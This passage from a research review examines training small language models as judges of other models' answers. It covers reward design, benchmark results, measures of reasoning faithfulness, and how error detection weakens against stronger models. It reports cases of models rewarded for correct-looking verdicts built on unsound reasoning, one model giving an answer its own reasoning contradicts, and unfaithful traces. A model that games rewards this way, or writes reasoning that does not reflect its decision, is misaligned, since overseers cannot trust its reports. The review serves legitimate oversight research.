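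TRACT also changes the loss. The ordinary loss treats a score as a word, so if the right score is 1, a judge that puts its probability on 5 pays the same as one that puts it on 2. Chiang and colleagues add a term for the distance between the right score and the judge's average score:

loss = λ · (Σ k · p(k | x, s) − y)² − log p(s, y | x)

Here k runs over the scores from 1 to 5, p(k | x, s) is the probability of score k after the trace, and λ sets the weight of the new term. When used, the judge outputs its average score, as in Wang and colleagues' method.

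For each kind of training, the table shows the average correlation between Mistral-7B's scores and the reference scores over four test sets. A correlation of 1 is perfect.

| Training material | Loss | Reasons before scoring | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | ordinary | no | 0.488 |
| GPT-4's traces and scores | ordinary | yes | 0.557 |
| Scores only | squared error | no | 0.623 |
| GPT-4's traces and scores | combined | yes | 0.556 |
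| The judge's own traces with the original scores (TRACT) | combined | yes | 0.650 |

Most of the improvement came from changing the loss. With the ordinary loss, adding reasoning traces raised the correlation by 0.07. Changing the loss without adding reasoning raised it by almost twice as much. Adding TRACT's reasoning to the new loss then raised it by only another 0.027, and most of that came from one test set, MT-Bench, where the correlation rose from 0.483 to 0.555. To get this gain, the judge also has to write a trace for every answer, which makes checking large volumes of text more expensive.

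Wang and colleagues found that small judges scored less accurately when prompted for explanations, but left open whether training could help. These results partly answer that question. Training can remove the drop in accuracy, but only if the traces suit the judge. With the combined loss, the judge trained on GPT-4's traces did clearly worse than the judge trained without traces. The experiment provides little evidence about judging strong models, however, because three of the four test sets contain answers from 2023 models such as Vicuna-13B and GPT-3.5.

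### Traces against answers alone

A fairer test of reasoning in training would train two copies of a model on the same examples, with the reasoning traces removed for one copy. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model read a question and several retrieved documents, then answered from the documents or refused if they lacked enough evidence. The models judged documents rather than another model's answers, but the decision to answer or refuse resembles a verifier's decision to accept or reject.

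In the trace version, the model first labels each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting it, or irrelevant. It then states how the documents relate, for example whether one is out of date, before it answers or refuses. The other version learned to answer or refuse straight away. The benchmark had 736 questions, and refusing was the correct response to 128 of them.

The main measure was refusal F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's refusals that were necessary) and recall (the share of necessary refusals that it made). F1 is low if either share is low. Trained without traces, Llama scored 79.6% and Qwen 74.3%. Trained with traces, they scored 93.4% and 88.1%, a gain of about 14 points each. Both untrained models scored 3% or less with the same short prompt, so training on answers alone produced most of the improvement.

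Most of the extra gain came from fewer unnecessary refusals. Llama trained on answers alone made 119 of the 128 necessary refusals but also refused 52 questions it could have answered. With traces, it made 127 of the necessary refusals and only 17 unnecessary ones. If refusing counts as rejecting, Llama's true positive rate rose from 91.5% to 97.2% and its true negative rate from 93.0% to 99.2%. Its balanced accuracy therefore rose from 92.2% to 98.2%, and Qwen's also rose by 6 points. The gain in F1 looks larger because necessary refusals are rare, so a few dozen unnecessary ones lower precision a lot.

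The comparison wasn't perfectly equal. The runs with traces used 3% to 6% more source examples. They also had 22% to 29% more training rows, because some rows taught only one part of the task, such as labelling documents. More importantly, the traces contained correct document labels that the other models never saw. Mishra and colleagues leave testing the same labels without a structured trace to future work, so the gain could come from the extra information rather than from learning to reason before deciding. The traces also made the outputs about ten times as long.

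### Rewarding the right verdict

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher to write traces, only a way to tell which verdicts are right. The judge receives a task and writes several judgements, which differ because it picks tokens partly at random. A program gives each judgement a reward. Most of the judges described here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward with the others in its group:

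advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the tokens in judgements with a positive advantage more likely and those in judgements with a negative advantage less likely. The method also limits how much each update can change the model.

In the grocery bill example, the right total is $57 and the judge has to accept or reject an answer of $53. Suppose it writes four judgements and gets a reward of 1 for each one that rejects the answer and 0 for each one that accepts it.

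| Judgement | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds correctly and gets $57 | reject | 1 | +0.58 |
| Notices that the tip is missing | reject | 1 | +0.58 |
| Multiplies wrongly and gets $61 | reject | 1 | +0.58 |
| Also forgets the tip and gets $53 | accept | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right verdict gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = 0.58 and the wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. If only one of the four verdicts had been right, it would have received +1.73, so a rare success has a strong effect.

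The third judgement gets full credit despite its wrong calculation, because the reward depends only on the verdict. This kind of training can therefore make verdicts more accurate without making the reasoning sound. The model learns nothing from tasks so easy that all four verdicts are right, or so hard that all four are wrong, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

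### JudgeLRM

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in this way. Their judge reasons about two answers and then scores each from 1 to 10. The training set had 100,000 examples with scores from GPT-4. Because the reward has several parts, judgements with the same verdict can still earn different amounts:

- 1 point for following the output format, with a penalty for breaking it
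- 2 points for ranking the answers as GPT-4 did, or −1.5 for failing to
- 1 point for matching both of GPT-4's scores exactly, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and the two errors add up to no more than 2
- 0.2 points if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's

If GPT-4 gave scores of 4 and 8, a judge that gives 3 and 9 receives 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8 points, while one that gives 8 and 4 receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Removing the rewards for scores close to GPT-4's and for a wide gap between the two scores lowered the 7B judge's F1 on the human-labelled test from 75.1% to 70.4%. Adding a reward for longer reasoning also lowered it, to 71.3%.

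That test, PandaLM, has about 1,000 pairs of answers that people marked as a win, a loss or a tie. The researchers also trained the same Qwen models by imitation on the same data. In their published example, the imitation judge gives its scores before explaining them, so it serves as a judge trained without reasoning.

| Judge | Agreement with people | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 68.5 | 51.6 |
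| Qwen2.5 3B, imitation, scores first | 70.6 | 66.1 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 77.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 64.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, imitation, scores first | 73.6 | 68.0 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 78.3 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 72.5 |

At 7B, JudgeLRM scored 15 F1 points higher than the untrained model and 7 points higher than the judge trained without reasoning. At 3B, the gains were about 21 and 6 points. Its lead over the other trained judge may not come from reasoning alone, because JudgeLRM also learned by reinforcement instead of imitation. On a second test, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, JudgeLRM agreed with them only 1.7 percentage points more often than the imitation-trained judge at 7B, and 0.1 points more often at 3B.

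Chen and colleagues argue that reasoning makes the difference. They divided PandaLM into five areas of use and estimated how many comparisons in each needed reasoning. The 7B judge led imitation by 4.5 points where 29% of the comparisons needed reasoning, and had no lead where 7% did. Five areas is a very small sample, and the estimates are doubtful because they rest on ratings from 1 to 10, apparently by a language model, of how much reasoning each comparison takes.

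One of the printed ratings concerns two answers to the equation x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. The rater called x = 2 correct and x = 0 incorrect, and gave the comparison a 3, which counts as needing no reasoning. But substituting 2 gives −20, not 0. The only real solution is 4, so both answers were wrong, and the human annotators had marked them as a tie. The rater misjudged how much reasoning the comparison needed because it didn't do the calculation.

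### J1

Reinforcement learning needs labels, and labels from GPT-4 are only as reliable as GPT-4's judgment. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, built 22,000 pairs of answers in which they already knew which was better. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was one that reached the wrong result. For 17,000 real user requests, they had a model write a distorted version of the request and used its answer to that version as the worse one. This method needs no human labels, but an answer to a different request may be easier to spot than a mistake by a strong model that understood the request.

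The judges were Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. During training, a judge earned 1 point for choosing the better of two answers and nothing otherwise. In another version, it earned the point only if it chose correctly whichever answer came first. The judges learned to write about 500 tokens for each comparison, often listing criteria and working out an answer of their own.

Training raised the 8B judge's score on RewardBench from 69.5% to 85.7%, about the same as the untrained 70B model's 85.4%. EvalPlanner, an 8B judge trained on the same pairs with an earlier method, scored 83.0%. But the researchers used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to keep, so J1's score there is probably somewhat too high.

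JudgeBench is a harder test of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and the 350 pairs used here contain answers from GPT-4o. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The untrained 8B model scored 32.3% and J1 scored 42.0%, but most of this gain reflects greater consistency. The untrained model was right 67.4% of the time with the answers in one order and 42.3% in the other, an average of 54.9%. J1 was right 63.1% and 51.4% of the time, an average of 57.3%, so training on reasoning raised average accuracy by only 2.4 points.

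Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an 8B judge to score one answer at a time. On JudgeBench, it gave the better answer the higher score in 57.7% of pairs, compared with 46.3% for untrained Llama scoring the same way. But while tied scores fell from 26.9% of pairs to 8.0%, wrong rankings rose from 26.8% to 34.3%. If ties were broken by coin toss, accuracy would be 59.8% before training and 61.7% after. This is a mixed result for oversight, because a tie at least shows the user that the judge couldn't tell the answers apart.

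J1 also doesn't clearly beat judges of its size that output a score without writing any reasoning. On PPE, a large set of answer pairs, the 8B J1 scored 59.8%, while ArmoRM-8B, one of these judges, scored 60.9%. However, J1 needed far less training data than ArmoRM, which learned from about a million pairs. RM-R1, another judge trained by reinforcement learning, appeared at about the same time as J1. Whitehouse and colleagues claim that J1 gets better results than RM-R1 and JudgeLRM with a tenth of the data, but their main comparisons include neither.

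### JudgePanel

In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined imitation with reinforcement learning and compared several kinds of training material on the same model. Their main judge, Qwen3-14B, is somewhat larger than the small models considered here. Its training traces are discussions among several strong models. Three speakers each give a verdict, discuss any disagreement, and pass the case to a final judge if they still can't agree.

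In one example, five shirts take four hours to dry in the sun, and two answers claim that 20 shirts would take 16 hours. One speaker prefers the clearer answer, but another notices that the shirts all dry at the same time, so the right answer is four hours. The final judge declares a tie. The researchers collected such discussions for pairs that people had already judged and kept about 8,500 that reached the human verdict. The 14B model learned to write every speaker's part itself.

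Reinforcement learning then gave it four rewards. The outcome reward is 1 for a right verdict, but a wrong verdict can still earn 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 if some or most of the speakers had been right earlier in the discussion. Another reward covers whether speakers changed their minds for the better. A third penalises discussions that turn a correct majority into a wrong verdict, and the last covers the format. The method calculates a separate advantage for each reward and adds them up with weights:

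total advantage = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄

During training, each reward's weight rises when the reward is below its target and falls when it is above. The model masters the format after about 50 steps, so the weight on format then drops and training focuses more on the verdict.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores style.

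| Training of Qwen3-14B | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 72.3 |
| Imitation of verdicts only | 87.8 | 76.3 |
| Imitation of one model's traces | 88.1 | 77.6 |
| Imitation of several separate evaluations and a majority vote | 88.5 | 78.6 |
| Imitation of panel discussions | 89.5 | 83.8 |
| Panel discussions, then reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 87.5 |

Adding ordinary reasoning traces to training on verdicts improved scores by only 0.3 points on one test and 1.4 on the other. Adding discussions helped more, especially on RM-Bench, where scores were 7.5 points higher than with verdicts alone. Discussions may help because they include objections and corrections, which a single model's trace often lacks. The complete method, which also uses reinforcement learning, scored 5 and 15 points higher on the two tests than the untrained model, and 3.5 and 11 points higher than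 the model trained only on verdicts.

Reinforcement learning did not always improve the judge. With standard GRPO and fixed weights, it scored 87.5% on RewardBench, 2 points below its score after imitation alone. Only the versions with separate advantages or changing weights scored higher than imitation alone on both tests. The discussions also take time to write. JudgePanel needed 1.5 minutes for 100 comparisons, while Think-J, a 32-billion-parameter judge that also learned by imitation and then reinforcement, needed one minute. Think-J scored 90.5% on RewardBench, less than a point below JudgePanel, but only 79.8% on RM-Bench.

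### Small trained judges against much larger models

All three papers report that a trained judge matched or beat a much larger model, but this depends on the benchmark and on where the answers came from. The table also includes CompassJudger-2-7B, a judge that learned by imitation and reinforcement. Qian and colleagues tested it for comparison.

| Trained judge | Benchmark | Score | Larger model | Its score | Who wrote the answers |
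|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-7B | PandaLM (F1) | 75.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5 | early open models |
| J1-8B | RewardBench | 85.7 | Llama-3.3-70B | 85.4 | a mix of models |
| J1-8B | PPE, checkable tasks | 59.2 | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.7 | four models |
| J1-8B | JudgeBench, right in both orders | 42.0 | Llama-3.3-70B | 48.6 | GPT-4o |
| CompassJudger-2-7B | JudgeBench | 63.4 | Llama-3.3-70B | 63.1 | GPT-4o and others |
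| JudgePanel-14B | JudgeBench | 74.5 | Skywork-Critic-70B | 65.8 | GPT-4o and others |

JudgeLRM's win over DeepSeek-R1 is the most striking result but the least secure. R1 agreed with people slightly more often, 78.7% of the time against 78.3%. When Chen and colleagues left out the ties, about a tenth of the test, the two had almost the same F1, 83.5% for JudgeLRM and 83.4% for R1. The two PandaLM items that they print in full contain answers from LLaMA-7B, OPT-7B, Cerebras-GPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B, early open models that were weaker than the judge. One of those answers, a set of study notes on American history, is easy to reject because it twice refers to the country's "tumultuous and tumultuous history".

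The win also didn't carry over to other tests. When Qian and colleagues ran JudgeLRM-7B on four benchmarks, it scored below its starting model on three. On JudgeBench it got 55.8% and the starting model got 57.7%, and on RewardBench they got 76.3% and 78.8%. The differences are small, and a different prompt might have suited JudgeLRM better. Still, a judge that reasoned better than R1 should easily beat the model it started from. JudgeLRM may have learned more about what GPT-4 and people prefer in one kind of answer than about how to find mistakes.

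JudgePanel's lead is larger, almost 9 points on JudgeBench over a 70B judge, but part of it comes from the starting model, Qwen3-14B. That model belongs to a newer generation than the 70B models in the comparison, and without any training as a judge it scored 86.2% on RewardBench, ahead of Llama-3.3-70B at 84.5%. It was also trained to reason before it became a judge, so it may solve some of JudgeBench's problems better than GPT-4o does, in which case it isn't a weak judge of a stronger model.

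CompassJudger-2-7B is the best evidence for the claim among judges under 10 billion parameters. It matched Llama-3.3-70B on JudgeBench and beat it by almost 5 points on RewardBench. It also chose the right answer in both orders of presentation slightly more often on JudgeBench, 49.7% of the time against 46.9%. A 70B Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than both, at 67.1% with the answers shown in one order. Training can therefore make a 7B judge about as accurate as an ordinary model ten times its size, but not as accurate as a 70B model trained to reason.

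J1 gives the clearest view of what happens when the answers come from a stronger model, because it tested the same 8B judge on both RewardBench and JudgeBench. Training added 16 points on RewardBench but only 2.4 points on GPT-4o's answers in JudgeBench, averaged over the two answer orders. An 8B Llama distilled from R1, which had been trained to reason but not to judge, scored 4 points higher than ordinary Llama on RewardBench and 2 points lower on JudgeBench. But JudgeBench's questions are also harder than most of RewardBench's, so the weaker results there could be due to the questions as much as to GPT-4o's skill.

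## How the quality of a small model's reasoning is measured

All the scores so far are based only on verdicts, so a judge that rejects a wrong answer gets full credit whatever reason it gives. Researchers have to measure the reasoning itself to find out whether a small judge reasons well.

In the grocery bill example, the generator answered $53 instead of $57 because it left out the $4 tip. Suppose a small judge rejects this answer because it calculates 25% of $40 as $8 and concludes that the $10 fee is wrong. The verdict is right, but the judge's reason for it is wrong, because the fee was correct.

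If the judge's comment goes back to the generator, the generator may change the fee to $8 and arrive at $51, which is further from the correct total of $57. If the generator had included the tip and answered $57, the judge could have rejected that answer because of the same false objection.

A critic can find the wrong step in a solution without understanding why it is wrong. In a handshake problem from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the critic picked out the step that people had marked as wrong, but it misunderstood the mistake, and its own correction gave 22 instead of the right answer, 12.

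A verdict and the reason for it can combine in four ways.

| Verdict | Reason | Grocery example | What it means for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | sound | rejects $53 because the tip is missing | the judge should do well on similar cases, and its comment helps to fix the answer |
| right | unsound | rejects $53 because "25% of $40 is $8" | the score records a success, but the judge may fail on the next case and its comment misleads |
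| wrong | sound | notices the missing tip, then accepts | anyone who reads the trace can recover the right verdict |
| wrong | unsound | forgets the tip too, and accepts | the error gets through, and only a better reader could find it in the trace |

Training can lead a model to reason soundly and still give a wrong answer. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model whenever its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. Late in training, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. It received the full reward because all its attempts gave 0 as the final answer.

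A little algebra shows how much luck a score can contain. Suppose a judge finds the real fault in a share s of the wrong answers and rejects a share g of the rest for an invented reason. Then

TNR = s + (1 − s)·g

If s is 40% and g is 50%, the true negative rate is 70%, but 30 of every 70 correct rejections are based on an invented fault. If the judge also invents faults in half of the correct answers, its balanced accuracy is 60%. Balanced accuracy therefore penalizes guessing, but it doesn't show which rejections were guesses.

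### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Final accuracy is the easiest measure to use because it needs only an answer key, but it misses flawed reasoning that still reaches the right answer. Two research groups estimated how much it misses by asking people to read reasoning traces. The traces came from models solving problems rather than judging answers, so they are indirect evidence about judges.

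*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems from twelve open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step for grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% for the MATH competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two olympiad-level sets. No model was much worse than the others, so in mathematics, problem difficulty seems to matter more than model size.

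The most direct evidence on small models comes from *ReTraceQA* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025). Seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered commonsense questions, and three annotators checked 2,421 reasoning traces and marked the first error in each flawed one. The paper's main figure for traces with a right answer but flawed reasoning is 17.9%, ranging from 14.7% to 24.0% across four sets of questions. It sometimes describes this as a share of all traces and once as a share of flawed ones, but its other numbers fit a share of all traces. About 60% of traces reached the right answer and, judging by the graders' scores, only about 42% were sound throughout. If 17.9% is a share of all traces, roughly 30% of the right answers rested on flawed reasoning.

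The researchers then had OpenAI's o1-mini grade new traces from the same models, with the right answers supplied. The table shows averages across the four sets of questions.

| Model | Right answer (%) | Right answer and sound reasoning (%) | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 23.4 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.9 | 36.9 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70.4 | 48.5 | 31% |
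| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.2 | 50.8 | 28% |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.2 | 53.4 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.0 | 67.5 | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.3 | 63.1 | 17% |

The drop is largest for the smallest models. It averages 18.6 points, from 68.3% to 49.7%, but grading errors account for some of it. On the human-labelled traces, the grader, o1-mini, accepted only about 82% of the sound ones and about 10% of the flawed ones. If its error rates were the same on the new traces, and s is the true share of sound ones, then 0.82s + 0.10(1 − s) = 0.497, which gives s ≈ 55% and a true drop of about 13 points.

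False facts were the most common kind of error, at 42% to 63% depending on the questions. One model's output included the claim that leaves are bees' main source of nectar. Faulty inferences made up about a third of errors. An example would be concluding that salt makes ice form more easily because it lowers the freezing point of water. A small judge can catch a faulty inference by reasoning through it, but catching a false fact requires knowledge of the correct one.

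### What can be wrong with a step

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) groups the criteria for grading a reasoning step under four properties. Each step in the table fails on the property listed beside it.

| Property | What it asks | Failing step |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does the step agree with the information given? | "The groceries cost $45." |
| Validity | Is the inference or calculation correct? | "25% of $40 is $8." |
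| Coherence | Has the trace already introduced what the step uses? | "$50 plus $7 is $57", with no mention of where the 7 comes from |
| Utility | Does the step help to reach the right answer? | "40 is an even number." |

The $7 step is valid, because the delivery charge and the tip add up to $7, but a reader has to work that out. How much a trace may leave out is partly subjective. For example, Lee and Hockenmaier cite an obvious statement, that a thing contains its parts, which is marked as a necessary step in one dataset but not in another.

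Validity and groundedness checks catch false statements, but a trace can pass both and still omit something important. Utility depends on the result. One way to measure it is to compare how well two models predict the right answer a to a question q, one trained with the reasoning text t and the other without it:

utility of t = log g(a | q, t) − log g′(a | q)

Here g and g′ are the probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. If a trace raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, its utility is log 4, or about 1.39. But a trace with a false step in the middle can also score well if it leads the model to the right answer.

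A grader that is good at one of these judgements may be poor at another. When Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results, graders that were good at judging validity were usually good at judging coherence, but validity and groundedness scores were only weakly related. Graders trained to predict whether a step leads to the right answer were clearly worse at finding invalid steps than graders built on the same model and trained on validity. A single score for "reasoning quality" can hide these differences. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) gives its grader the right answer and has it mark faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality separately, each from 1 to 5.

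Thinking mode also makes reasoning harder to grade. Models trained to reason try an idea, notice that it fails and go back, and a grader that checks one step at a time may mark the abandoned idea as an error. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this by letting a grader see the steps after the one it was grading. The grader misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them.

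### Finding the first wrong step

Most benchmarks for step-level grading require graders to find only the first error, because later steps may follow correctly from a false number, and it's unclear whether to count those steps as right. For example, one problem in *ProcessBench* is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360 to get 208. It then states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign and leads to 28 instead of 152. A grader gets credit only for naming the step with the false identity. If a solution has no errors, the grader has to say so.

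The score combines the accuracy E on flawed solutions with the accuracy C on sound ones:

F1 = 2·E·C / (E + C)

This F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of sound traces a grader recognises and the share of errors it locates, not of precision and recall. It is much stricter than a plain average. One 7B grader in *ReTraceQA* recognised 95.3% of the sound traces on a set of questions and located 4.2% of the errors, which gives an average of about 50% but an F1 of 8%.

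The table gives *ProcessBench* scores. Those for the trained graders that write an analysis come from Zhang and colleagues' own comparison.

| Grader | How it grades | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | prompted | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | prompted | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | trained, gives only a label for each step | 56.5 |
| R-PRM-7B | trained, writes an analysis first | 70.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | trained, writes an analysis first | 74.3 |
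| GPRM-4B | trained, writes an analysis first and sees later steps | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | prompted | 61.2 |
| o1-mini | prompted | 87.9 |

The prompted results are from 2024, and newer small models would probably do better. Still, training has clearly made small graders much better at this task, and the best 4B and 7B graders now beat a prompted 72B model from 2024. It is less clear how much of that improvement comes from writing an analysis, because the graders also differ in their training data. On PRMBench, another test of step-level grading, GenPRM-7B scored 67.4 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which writes no analysis, scored 65.5. The solutions in *ProcessBench* also come from 2024 models, so a recent small grader may be checking work by a model no stronger than itself.

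The skill doesn't carry over reliably to other subjects. On *ReTraceQA*'s commonsense traces, five small graders trained on mathematics scored between 4.4 and 40.7, while GPT-4o scored 61.4. But on failed runs by AI agents, GPRM-4B found the earliest error 47% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. Newer benchmarks extend the task to logic and science (*LSR-Ben*, 2026) and to agents that use tools (*AgentProcessBench*, 2026). The latter also reports how many steps a grader labels correctly, which gives long runs more weight.

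A grader can still identify the faulty step for the wrong reason, as the handshake critic did. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* therefore gives credit only if the critic's correction also leads to a valid solution. Graders that output only a label can't be tested this way.

### Cutting or changing the trace

A trace can be sound without having affected the verdict. The model may have settled on a verdict early and then written an argument for it. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the trace and checking whether the verdict changes. In the grocery example, a researcher could stop the judge just before its verdict, correct its line to "25% of $40 is $10", and let it continue. If it now accepts the answer, the false line caused the rejection. If it still rejects the answer, it may have had another reason, such as the missing tip, or the stated reason may have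 played no part.

In a related test, *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B questions that it had got wrong after reasoning from misleading documents, and counted how many it got right under new conditions.

| What the model had when answering | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Right and misleading documents, no trace | 41.5% | 18.1% |
| The same documents and half a trace | 46.8% | 27.7% |
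| The same documents and a full trace | 48.0% | 29.6% |
| A trace and no documents | 50.7% | 30.3% |

The trace clearly influenced the answers, and half of it produced more than 80% of the full effect on both sets of questions. Much of what this small model wrote therefore made little difference to its answers. These effects are measured as shares of earlier failures, not as overall accuracy.

These tests catch reasoning that doesn't affect the answer, and they need no grader because a program can compare the answers. However, they don't detect errors in the reasoning. A judge that rejects an answer because it believes 25% of $40 is $8 still counts as faithful, since its verdict follows from its reasoning. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may have been able to reach it without the trace. This is a particular problem for verifiers, whose confidence can fall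 substantially before "reject" changes to "accept". Tracking the probability of each verdict would make the tests more sensitive.

### Faithfulness and later learning

Rahman and colleagues use "faithful" in another sense. They call a trace faithful if it contains what is needed to justify the final answer and is consistent with that answer, even when the answer is wrong. This definition depends only on the text, so an argument the model made up after choosing its answer could qualify. Lee and Hockenmaier note that researchers use the word in both senses.

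To measure reasoning quality, Rahman and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 use a rubric to label each response as aligned (1), partially aligned (½) or misaligned (0). At selected points in training, they sampled 16 responses to each of 8 problems. The faithfulness rate is the share of those 128 responses with a given label.

Researchers wanted to know why reinforcement learning with poor supervision works for some small models and not for others. In one experiment, they trained each model on only eight mathematics problems. The table shows when each model's training reward came within 1% of its maximum and how much the model had improved by then on MATH-500, a test of 500 other problems.

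| Model | Training steps | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55 | 10.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |

Llama learned the eight problems fastest and gained least on new ones. Its responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the small gain. But far fewer of its correct answers had reasoning that supported them. The researchers conclude that it was memorising answers and writing loosely related text around them.

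The faithfulness rate did not separate the models in every subject. On science problems it was high for all of them, and on graph puzzles it was similar for Llama and Qwen. There, the models that learned more were the ones with greater diversity among their faithful responses. To measure diversity, the researchers sorted responses into K groups with similar reasoning and calculated

diversity = (exp(H) − 1) / (K − 1)

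where H is the entropy of the group sizes. Two groups of eight score 1, and so do sixteen groups of one. The formula measures how evenly the responses are spread over the groups, not how many approaches the model found, which makes this result harder to interpret.

A second experiment trained two copies of the 3B Llama model before reinforcement learning, with the aim of making it more faithful. One copy learned from full reasoning traces for 43,500 problems, and the other learned from the final solutions alone. Training on traces raised the faithfulness rate. That copy then improved both when reinforcement learning used eight problems and when it used majority-vote rewards, while the other stayed flat or got worse. With wrong labels on 70% of the problems, neither improved much unless it had first trained on a large amount of mathematical text. This is better evidence that faithfulness helps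 than the comparison between Llama and Qwen, but the traces also taught the model more mathematics, so faithfulness may not be the cause of the improvement.

The evidence behind these measurements is limited. Rahman and colleagues tracked faithfulness during training, so their results are stronger evidence that faithfulness accompanies learning than that it predicts learning. They checked o3's labels against those of two other models on 16 responses from a single Qwen model. Agreement was substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.75 and 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but with so few responses, changing one label shifts raw agreement by about 6 percentage points.

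### Can a model grade reasoning it can't do?

Researchers want to measure a small judge's reasoning because they aren't sure that a model can tell good answers from bad ones. Using another model, o3, to grade the reasoning traces raises the same doubt, since a grader that can't tell whether an answer is right may be unable to grade the reasoning behind it.

*ReTraceQA* gives the clearest evidence for this objection, because Molfese and colleagues tested the same graders with and without the right answer. Having the answer raised o1-mini's F1 from 62.3 to 74.4. Almost all of the gain came from flawed traces, where it located the first error 68% of the time with the answer and 52% without it. Llama-3.3-70B gained about as much, but DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing. In real oversight there is no right answer to supply, so the scores without it are the relevant ones.

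People also have trouble finding errors in a finished solution when they aren't sure how to solve the problem themselves. The experts who labelled *ProcessBench* hesitated in these cases, so the researchers eventually gave them reference solutions.

The objection applies more to some measures than to others. Comparing answers before and after a cut takes no judgement. Checking whether a trace supports its own answer takes some, but a grader doesn't need to know chemistry to see that a calculation ending in 68.4 grams doesn't support a final answer of 0. The grader's own ability matters most for judging validity and factual truth.

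Testing graders against human labels before relying on them works, and the labels seem hard to replace. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a grader trained on automatically generated labels scored very low on *ProcessBench*. But human labels become scarce where oversight matters most. *ProcessBench* discarded about 30% of its solutions because too few experts agreed on the labels, and those solutions probably included many of the hardest.

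Researchers can avoid needing an expert to locate errors by planting the errors themselves. They corrupt one step of a correct solution, so they know where the error is. Zhang and colleagues trained GPRM partly on planted errors. But a planted error may stand out from the text around it, whereas a model's own mistake usually fits the argument that led to it. A grader could therefore do well on planted errors and miss a model's own mistakes.

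The strongest reply is to use problems that a program can check. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends verifying arithmetic, testing constraints, checking formal proofs and rerunning an agent's tool calls wherever possible, instead of asking whether a trace looks plausible. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses planning problems to generate labels for individual steps, since a program can work out whether each action is allowed. Such checks don't depend on any model's judgement, but they cover only what a program can read. A program that checked the arithmetic in the $53 answer would pass every line, because the mistake is a missing step that a grader can find only by understanding the question.

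## How error detection falls as the judged model gets stronger

Zhou and colleagues tested how well judges detect errors in weaker and stronger models' answers to the same questions. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, each as both a generator and a verifier. Every verifier wrote a chain of thought before its verdict, so the main experiment shows which errors a judge misses when it reasons, but not how much reasoning improves its judgments.

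The problems came from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 mathematics problems from eight, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions from one, and 901 language reasoning problems from three, such as deciding whether a conclusion follows from a passage. Each model answered every problem 64 times. The share of correct answers measured the model's ability, and the average share across the generators measured how easy the problem was.

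Strong models fail mostly on hard problems, so a simple comparison would confuse the strength of the generator with the difficulty of the problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the true negative rate only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer from each generator per problem. They calculated the true positive rate in the same way, on problems that every generator solved at least once.

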